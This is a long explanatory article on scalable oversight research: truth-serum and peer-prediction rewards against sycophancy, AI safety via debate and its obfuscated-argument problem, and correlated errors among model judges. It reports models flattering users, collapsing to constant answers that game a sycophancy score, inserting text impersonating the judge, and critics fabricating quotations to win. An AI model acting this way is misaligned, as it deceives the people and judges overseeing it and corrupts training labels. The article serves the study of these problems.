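One model gives 64 responses to the same true-or-false question. The prompt includes a false or misleading remark from the user, such as "I am from Erdenet and Erdenet is the capital" before a question about Mongolia. Each response contains an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The Bayesian Truth Serum then scores the 64 responses against one another, with its two scores weighted equally, and the total is each response's reward. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard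 deviation, and makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Every respondent in this design is the same model with the same prompt, so the respondents share a prior, which other peer-prediction methods have to assume. Given the prompt, their responses are also independent draws from the model's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

Suppose the correct answer is "true", the user insists on "false", and 24 of the 64 responses follow the user. If every response forecasts an even split, "true" is more common than expected, so it earns 0.19, while "false" earns −0.32. After the adjustment for the group, training pushes "true" up with a strength of 0.77 and "false" down with a strength of 1.29. If 40 responses follow the user instead, with the same forecasts, these numbers swap and the model learns to follow the user.

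A single group can therefore reward sycophancy, and the theorems concern the average over many questions. Besides showing that a large group can't gain by agreeing on a rule in advance, Mytsyk and colleagues prove two things about that average:

- A response earns the most by forecasting honestly, whatever answer it gives, so only its answer is worth distorting.
- In a large group, a response that always adopts the user's view earns less than one that reports its own signal, both when every other response is honest and when some fixed share of the group is sycophantic.

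One of their examples shows how the averaging works. Suppose the forecasts are always close to 50%. Adopting the user's view earns an information score of 0.59 on a question where 90% of the model's signals favour that view, and −1.61 where only 10% do. Honest reporting earns 0.37 on both. If the two kinds of question are equally common, honesty averages 0.37 and adopting the user's view averages −0.51. Sycophancy scores higher on the questions where the user's view matches what the model already believed, so following the user does the least harm there.

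The theorem ranks expected rewards, and Mytsyk and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove training will make the model less sycophantic. Here too, reversing every answer earns the same expected reward as honesty, but a model that starts near honesty would have to pass through strategies with lower rewards to get there.

### Groups that all agree

If all 64 responses give the same answer and forecast it with certainty, they all earn zero, so training does not push the model away from unanimity. A model that reaches this state on every question stays there.

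The reward can even favor moving toward that state. Suppose 63 responses follow the user, one gives the correct answer, and all of them forecast an even split. The 63 score 0.06 each, and the correct one scores −4.08. Accurate forecasts would remove the advantage of following the user, so the protection depends on the model learning to forecast before it learns to conform. Mytsyk and colleagues predicted that sycophancy would rise at the start of training, while the forecasts were still poor. Sycophancy did rise then in four of their five runs with serum-based rewards, but they ran each setting only once, so they can't rule out noise.

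Two runs collapsed into constant answers. In one, the team had removed the forecasting reward, so nothing kept the forecasts accurate. In the other, the base model was Microsoft's Phi-3. A model that always gives the same answer never changes it under pressure, so it gets a perfect sycophancy score. The collapse shows up only in its accuracy, which falls to about 50% on a balanced test. The team therefore picked an earlier checkpoint for Phi-3 by hand, using correct answers that the reward does not use.

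### Fewer flips with no new knowledge

In the main experiment, the team trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. They asked each test question with and without the user's remark and counted how often the answer changed. The answer changed on 23% of the questions before training and 4% after. Accuracy with the remark rose from 80% to 93%.

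Accuracy without the remark went from 97% to 95%, a change of two questions. The model knew nearly all the answers before training, and training let it give them under pressure almost as often as without it. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their results are not evidence about correctness, and that the same reward would preserve the errors of a model with wrong beliefs.

Some of the flips may reflect confusion about the task rather than deference. In one example, the question is whether pregnant people should take prenatal vitamins, and the user remarks that the vitamins cause birth defects. The untrained model reasons that the remark is false and the vitamins are important, then answers "false". In the example about Mongolia, the model reasons that Ulaanbaatar is the capital and the user is mistaken, so the answer is "false". In both traces, the model appears to have judged the user's remark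 instead of answering the question. Training that fixed this confusion would lower the flip rate, as would training that reduced sycophancy.

The effect was also uneven across models. On the same test, the flip rate fell by 9 points for Phi-3 at the hand-picked checkpoint, but rose slightly for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-4B started at 10%, which left less room to improve. In a second benchmark, the user pushes back over five turns, and the score is the number of turns the model holds its position. All five models improved, and the gain was statistically significant for three. SmolLM3-3B went from 2.8 turns to 3.6.

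Training on labelled data worked at least as well where labels were available. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers cut SmolLM3-3B's flip rate to 1% with a small fraction of the computation. The case for the serum is therefore strongest where nobody can supply labels, but the researchers could check the answers to the true-or-false questions used here.

### Which part of the payment does the work

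Mytsyk and colleagues varied the reward to find out why training helped. The table gives the change in percentage points for SmolLM3-3B.

| Reward | Change in flip rate | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full serum | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Correct answers from the key | −18.0 | +17 |

The full serum did nearly as well as training on the answer key. The information score alone led to the collapse described above. Surprisingly, the prediction score removed most of the sycophancy, even though it depends only on the forecast and the group's answers. The theory predicts no such effect. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. The model was told in its prompt that it would be rewarded for answers more common than expected, which may have influenced it regardless of the actual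 reward. Alternatively, responses with the majority answer may also have contained better forecasts of the majority.

They then replaced the serum with three other reward rules. Peer Truth Serum doesn't require a forecast. It keeps a record R of how often the model has given each answer to a question. A response with answer x gets a reward of C / R(x) − C if it matches a peer's answer, and −C otherwise. If R is 80% "true" and 20% "false" and C is 0.2, the reward is 0.05 for a match on "true" and 0.80 for a match on "false". An answer's expected reward is therefore positive when the peer is more likely to give it than its frequency in R.

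Robust Bayesian Truth Serum adapts Bayesian Truth Serum to small groups. To score an answer, it shifts another response's forecast towards that answer, then rewards the answer according to how well the shifted forecast fits a third response's answer. A randomised variant also fixes the group's total reward, so that no group can increase it by coordinating.

| Payment rule | Truthful equilibrium | Change in flip rate | Change in accuracy under pressure |
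|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Very large groups | −19.0 | +13 |
| Robust version | Groups of three or more | +11.3 | −13 |
| Robust version, randomised | Small groups, with total pay fixed | +0.2 | −5 |
| Peer Truth Serum | Only if beliefs fit the record R | −15.0 | +14 |

The rules with the firmest guarantees at the group size used did worst, so a truthful equilibrium was not enough to make the training work, and rules with weak guarantees could still succeed. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers explains the difference, because only the two rules that give it reduced sycophancy. They add that the robust rules are also much noisier, since each reward depends on one or two other responses, while the serum's depends on all 64.

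A short calculation suggests that noise is a serious rival explanation. Under the robust rule, let y be the borrowed forecast for "true", p the actual chance that the third response answers "true", and δ the smaller of y and 1 − y. Answering "true" then earns 4δ(p − y) more on average than answering "false". This is positive exactly when "true" is more common than forecast, so the robust rule, like the serum, favours surprisingly common answers. In the group with 40 responses for "true", 24 for "false" and even forecasts, the average advantage of "true" under the robust rule is 0.25, but individual payments vary with a standard deviation of about 0.48. Under the serum, the advantage in the same group is 0.51, with no such variation.

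If noise is the explanation, averaging the rewards over many peers might make the robust rules work. Testing this would help distinguish between the two explanations. Repeating the runs would also help, since each result in the table comes from a single run.

### Doing without separate peers

Other researchers have also tried to train a model on the structure of its own answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model. The search favours labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) writes mutual predictability as

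Σ_n log₂ Pr(label n | all the other labelled items),

which is high when the model, shown every other item with its label, would give the remaining item the label it has. This is close to the probability of the whole set of labels, which would condition each label only on those before it. The sum is an approximation of a kind that statistical physicists also use because it is cheaper to compute.

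The players here are in effect the labels, each scored by how well the others predict it. The uninformative equilibrium reappears because a model given a long list of claims all labelled "correct" will probably predict "correct" for the next one. Requiring logical consistency works against this, since two contradictory claims can't both be correct.

The researchers used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, without human labels, and it performed comparably to a version trained with human supervision. Their explanation is that pretrained models already represent concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, and that the search elicits them. If they are right, the method resembles the two peer-prediction systems, which also appear to elicit existing knowledge.

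*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) goes further and removes the second player from peer prediction. It replaces the peer's answer with a fresh answer by the same worker to the same task, and the payoff estimates how much information the worker's answers carry about the task. The method needs neither a second model nor an expert. However, no differently trained peer can expose the worker's errors, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will always agree with itself.

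## Setting players against each other before a judge

Rewards based on other players' reports cannot expose an error that all the players share, because a player loses no reward by repeating it. Debate gives players a reason to look for errors, since a player wins only when its opponent loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for questions too hard for a human judge to settle alone.

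Two models each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Each model tries to maximise its probability of winning, and the two probabilities sum to 1, so the game is effectively zero-sum. The winning answer becomes the label. After training, a developer can skip the argument and use a model's opening answer, because a model trained to win should open with an answer it can defend.

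### Why lying together stops paying

Suppose both players know the right answer, and each chooses to defend either that answer or a wrong one. When one is honest and the other lies, the honest player wins with probability w. When they make the same choice, each wins half the time. The table gives the row player's probability of winning.

| | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | w |
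| Lies | 1 − w | 0.5 |

If w is above 0.5, honesty is better whether the opponent is honest or lying, so the only equilibrium is for both players to be honest. Two liars earn 0.5 each, no more than two honest players, and either could earn more by telling the truth, whereas under output agreement a player that stopped saying "correct" while its partner kept saying it would earn less. If w is below 0.5, lying is better against either opponent, and the only equilibrium is for both to lie.

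Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which means that w is above 0.5. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) provides some evidence for the claim, reporting that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. But its questions had no known right answers, so it does not show that true positions win.

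### How a limited judge can settle a large question

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until a single number remains.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
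|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up at each step and that 15 is not prime. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, so she can't avoid being caught. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false number to pick. Doubling the range adds one round, so 60 rounds are enough for a range of about a billion billion numbers.

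Irving and colleagues prove a general version. If H is the judge's procedure and q the question, the answer is "yes" under optimal play when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on, until the judge says yes. With enough rounds, a judge limited to a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computing can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponentially long.

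"Optimal play" here means that both players have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know the true count in every range, which takes an enormous calculation for a billion billion numbers. The theorem also assumes a judge that applies H without error, and neither assumption holds for real players and judges.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The first assumption failed in tests with people. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

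Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a large number known not to be prime. The honest player runs a standard test showing this and proves that the test works. The dishonest player picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but if the honest player could reliably tell which, it could factor the number, which is believed to be infeasible. Splitting the claims further does not help. If each level of the argument divides a claim into ten, six levels produce a million small claims, of which only a handful are false, so a claim checked at random will almost certainly be true.

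The dishonest player can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and nearly every step it checks in either one is correct.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to support almost anything. To side with the honest player on a single small step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is more than most people can justify.

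In the table's terms, w can fall to 0.5 or lower even though both players know which answer is right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because it would fail only if it had many flaws.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, respond by having the players write out their reasoning. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice lies, at least one step is false, and Bob can find it by doing the same reasoning himself. An honest player therefore needs only a polynomial amount of computing to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does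 not grow with the length of the argument.

Some steps are matters of opinion, so in a second protocol Alice states the probability that a person would agree. In one example, she reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out one study, saying that a rater would call it flawed with probability ¾. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to ¾.

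The number of ratings depends only on K, which limits how far the final answer can move when the probabilities of individual judgments change. With the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings even when K is 1, because the raters' share has to match Alice's figure to within 1 part in 600. A computer-checked version of the proof uses other constants. A practical system would accept a looser match, which would weaken the guarantee.

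The larger difficulty is writing out the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can check may be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. A related paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), keeps the efficient checking but has a single prover convince the judge, without an opponent.

### Letting the opponent be uncertain

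Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate and change what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that they are true, including how they depend on one another. Alice then picks the subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1). Apart from a weight that grows each round, her payoff is

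(+1, 0 or −1) × (outcome − Bob's probability),

and Bob loses what she gains. In the last round a human judgment supplies the outcome. In earlier rounds it comes from Bob's own new estimates for the next set of subclaims, so Alice profits if he contradicts himself.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. In the older form of debate, Bob would have to name it. Here he can say that one claim is false but he doesn't know which, and give each a 0.9 probability of being true. If Alice doesn't know either, she can only guess. When she picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing.

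However, a dishonest Bob can do the same to a true argument. If the conclusion depends on ten claims that are all true, he can report that exactly one is false and give each a 0.9 probability of being true. He then rejects the conclusion while being only 0.1 off on each claim, so Alice gains little by exposing him.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim is changed from its true value with probability at most ε. If the conclusion requires ten claims to all hold, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable findings would have to be changed to overturn it.

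An honest prover with a stable argument can then expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With d = 5, this is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 10. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates for a useful signal, so training on fragile arguments quickly becomes impractical. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even when it is true, which is the safer error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a computer-checkable language and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

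Their main result is that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at every equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can. The current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the original theorem caused by its definition of stability. Two gaps remain between the theorem and a working system. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training would find him.

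### Debates before weaker judges

Experiments have used much simpler debates. In the first, by Irving and colleagues, two agents took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that received no other input. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for opposing answers to a reading-comprehension question. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments. The debates helped weaker judges answer correctly, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. This was encouraging, since training for persuasion could have helped the debater defending the wrong answer just as much. But the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the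 passage, so part of the gain came from the debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes that advantage by letting the judge see everything. A stronger model proposes a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, a critic of the same strength agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model labels the solution right or wrong. The paper compares this with consultancy, where the proposer argues alone. The table shows the change in macro-F1, which weights recognising right and wrong answers equally, and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

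| Debaters and judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, and the last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer is the most harmful error when labels serve as training rewards. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, though *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky,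 Nakasako and Goyal) reports the same split after adding mathematics problems.

Almost all of the exchange's effect on the verdicts came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the rebuttals changed few verdicts, so these experiments don't support the long exchanges the theory relies on. They also don't test an equilibrium, because nobody trained the models to win and the critic was free to agree.

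### Training the players to win

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both a solver of competition-style mathematics problems and a critic that attacks the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

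At its best, the solver reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a solver trained on the judge's votes without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training if accuracy began to fall. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic.

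The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the team limited critiques to 150 words. Some prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but because it was rewarded for winning, it rarely did so late in training. When the team deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solver, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably lead players to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrain them.

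Training a critic to be honest was harder. A critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the team rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Being able to classify solutions correctly was therefore not enough to convince the judge.

### When people judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. People chose the right claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. In the group with a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return to chance. The groups finished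 9 points apart, but with about a hundred people in each, that difference is not reliable.

When models judged the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far rhetoric alone can move a human judge. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, fuller of jargon or fallacies, or more reliant on a first impression. The facts of the story stayed the same, but verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If honest debaters normally won 55% of the time, a shift of that size would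 lower their win rate w to about 46%, and lying would become the equilibrium.

The team kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect than these did. But training selects in a similar way, since it reinforces whatever wins.

### Discussion without a payoff

Many papers use "multi-agent debate" to mean a discussion rather than a contest before a judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and often a majority vote produces the final label. The medical diagnosis experiment by Pokharel and Dantu worked in a similar way, without the vote. No player in such a discussion gets a reward for winning or for being right, so there is no best reply and no equilibrium in the strict sense. The models may stop changing their answers, but that only means their prompts no longer lead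 them to revise. In *SLMJury* (2026), no group of models judged answers more accurately through such a discussion than its strongest member did alone.

Without opposing payoffs, the models have no particular reason to look for errors, and they may follow the majority. Carro and colleagues observed this when they gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conflicting beliefs about a topic and had them discuss a debate on it that all three had read. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Across the three-copy panels, a minority copy that was right gave up its answer more often (25.8%) than one that was wrong corrected itself (17.7%). The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, where minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the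 time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

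## Do different models make different mistakes?

Della Penna and Reid's exam-grading example showed that a payment computed only from the players' reports cannot distinguish a shared truth from a shared bias. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) extend the point in *Consensus is Not Verification*, arguing that when models' errors are correlated, no rule that uses only their votes, confidence and predictions can reliably separate a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one. They were writing about pooling votes, but the argument applies equally to output agreement, peer prediction and the truth serum. In a debate the judge also sees arguments, but if both debaters share a mistake, neither has a reason to attack it.

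How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, three labellers are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a label that all three give is right 93% of the time. If each is still right 70% of the time overall, but a fifth of the items are misleading and each labeller is right on only 10% of those, a unanimous label is right only 77% of the time.

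### Why a shared mistake pays

Peer prediction rewards a model for reports that help predict a peer's reports. A mistake that both models make does this as well as a fact that both know. The table shows the effect for the determinant payment from Peer Elicitation Games, using batches of eight tasks in which half of the answers are right. In the first row, the peer is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent. In the other rows, the misleading items fool the peer as described above.

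| Labeller | Accuracy | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the peer's | 70% | 0.23 |
| Fooled by the same items as the peer | 70% | 2.43 |
| Expert, right on 85% of every kind of item | 85% | 0.71 |
| Expert that spots the misleading items and reverses its label on them | 71% | 2.29 |

Two labellers fooled by the same items earn ten times as much as two equally accurate labellers with independent errors. The expert is the most accurate labeller but earns less than a third as much as a fooled one. If the expert can spot the misleading items, it triples its payment by giving the popular wrong label on them.

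Kong's proof that honesty is the best strategy holds in the first three rows, where the labellers can't tell the items apart in advance. Two other results fail because they assume conditional independence: the gain in accuracy that Chen and colleagues expect from the vote, and Kong's method of ranking players by their payments, which would put the expert last among the labellers paired with the fooled peer. The score that Qiu and colleagues use has the same weakness, because shared mistakes add to the mutual information it measures.

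### Polling five models 125 times

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether any way of pooling votes avoids the problem. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ tests factual knowledge, Com2Sense tests common sense, and a new set of forecasting questions covers events after the models' training data ended. The fourth set was 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions that excludes those leading models could answer when it was created. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question.

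The team compared five rules: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by how popular each model expected its answer to be, and the surprisingly popular rule. None consistently beat the average single answer. On the forecasting questions, every rule did about as well as a coin toss. On BoolQ, a majority vote over 25 samples raised gpt-oss-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but changed the accuracy of each of the other four models by about two points or less.

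The most dramatic result is the hardest to trust. On Com2Sense, gpt-oss-20B was right in 62.5% of its single answers but only 38.9% of its majority votes. For both figures to hold, at least 39% of the single answers, on average, must have been right on the questions the majority got wrong, so many votes must have been close. Close votes should flip easily, yet the most common answer on Com2Sense changed in only 1.5% of cases when the team altered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the team extracted or pooled the answers.

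The surprisingly popular rule did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, where choosing the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time. An appendix reports that the rule brought large gains there, but the model-by-model scores of 8% to 29% contradict this. The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards surprisingly common answers, so on these questions it would mostly have rewarded wrong ones. However, the models' single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time on these questions, so doing the opposite of almost any rule would have scored well, which weakens this evidence against the rule. On the other three sets, the reversed rule did no better than chance. The rule needs an informed minority, like the people who knew that Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, and the team found little sign of one.

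The models' forecasts of the vote closely matched the actual vote, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. A game that rewards models for predicting their peers can therefore reward them even when they don't know the answer.

To check whether the models agree only because they know the same things, the researchers gave them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. These questions have no correct answer, but some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. The researchers conclude that models share tendencies that come from how they are built and trained. Another possible explanation is that some of the strings contain one of the four letters, and several models may simply pick the letter they see.

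The test was limited because all the questions had two possible answers and four of the five models came from two families. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues accept that pooling could work if models had separate training data or could consult outside evidence. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a related paper at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, suggests treating agreement among models as a possible warning that a question needs checking.

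### Better models, more similar errors

Larger studies confirm that the problem goes beyond these five models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

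Using models from different companies helped only a little. On the Stanford leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. A model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher agreed with others on errors about 5 points more often.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. It is

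(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 76% of the time, the measure is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. It rose as models became more capable.

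Both teams also found that shared errors distort grading. A model judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that resemble it. In one case Goel and colleagues describe, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

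### How many labellers is a panel worth?

A standard formula turns error correlation into a number of independent labellers. Suppose n labellers have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation r. The average of their errors has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent errors has variance σ² / m. The two are equal when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

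which is the effective number of labellers. As n grows, m never exceeds 1/r.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula, the three models are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent labellers. Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be worth only about 1.3.

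The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so two models' errors on the same question both include the same outcome. Someone who always forecasts 30% and someone who always forecasts 60% have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has copied the other. Spiro compares 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, which may have measured errors differently.

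*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that labeled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The mean error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. A second method, which does not assume equal correlations, gave the same figure. The judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

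Using judges from different developers did not help here either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two judges, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of labellers to 1.9. For simulated panels of ten people, the effective number was 4.0 to 5.8. This comparison somewhat favours people, because people's votes also defined the right answer.

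Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested stronger judges, though the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these. The judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt, on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The table compares their panels with Kohli's, with accuracy in percent.

| Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Average member's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
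|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 67.5 | 72.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92 | 93.3 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89 | 90.0 |
| All eleven judges | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78 | 91.5 |

The panel with the lowest effective number has the most accurate vote. The formula describes how much an average varies, but does not measure how good the labellers are or whether they share the same biases. Adding five weak judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective number and raised the vote's accuracy by 1.5 points, but a panel of just the three strongest judges was more accurate than all eleven. On a second benchmark, about safety, the eleven judges did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three strongest.

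A panel's effective number of judges can rise while its labels get worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on a fifth of 2,000 items, choosing items where most of another panel of ten judges preferred the response that was now wrong. The measured correlation fell and the panel's effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but accuracy fell to 79.1% on the labels that at least three quarters of the judges supported. The mistakes were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, so averaging the correlation over all pairs of judges hid them.

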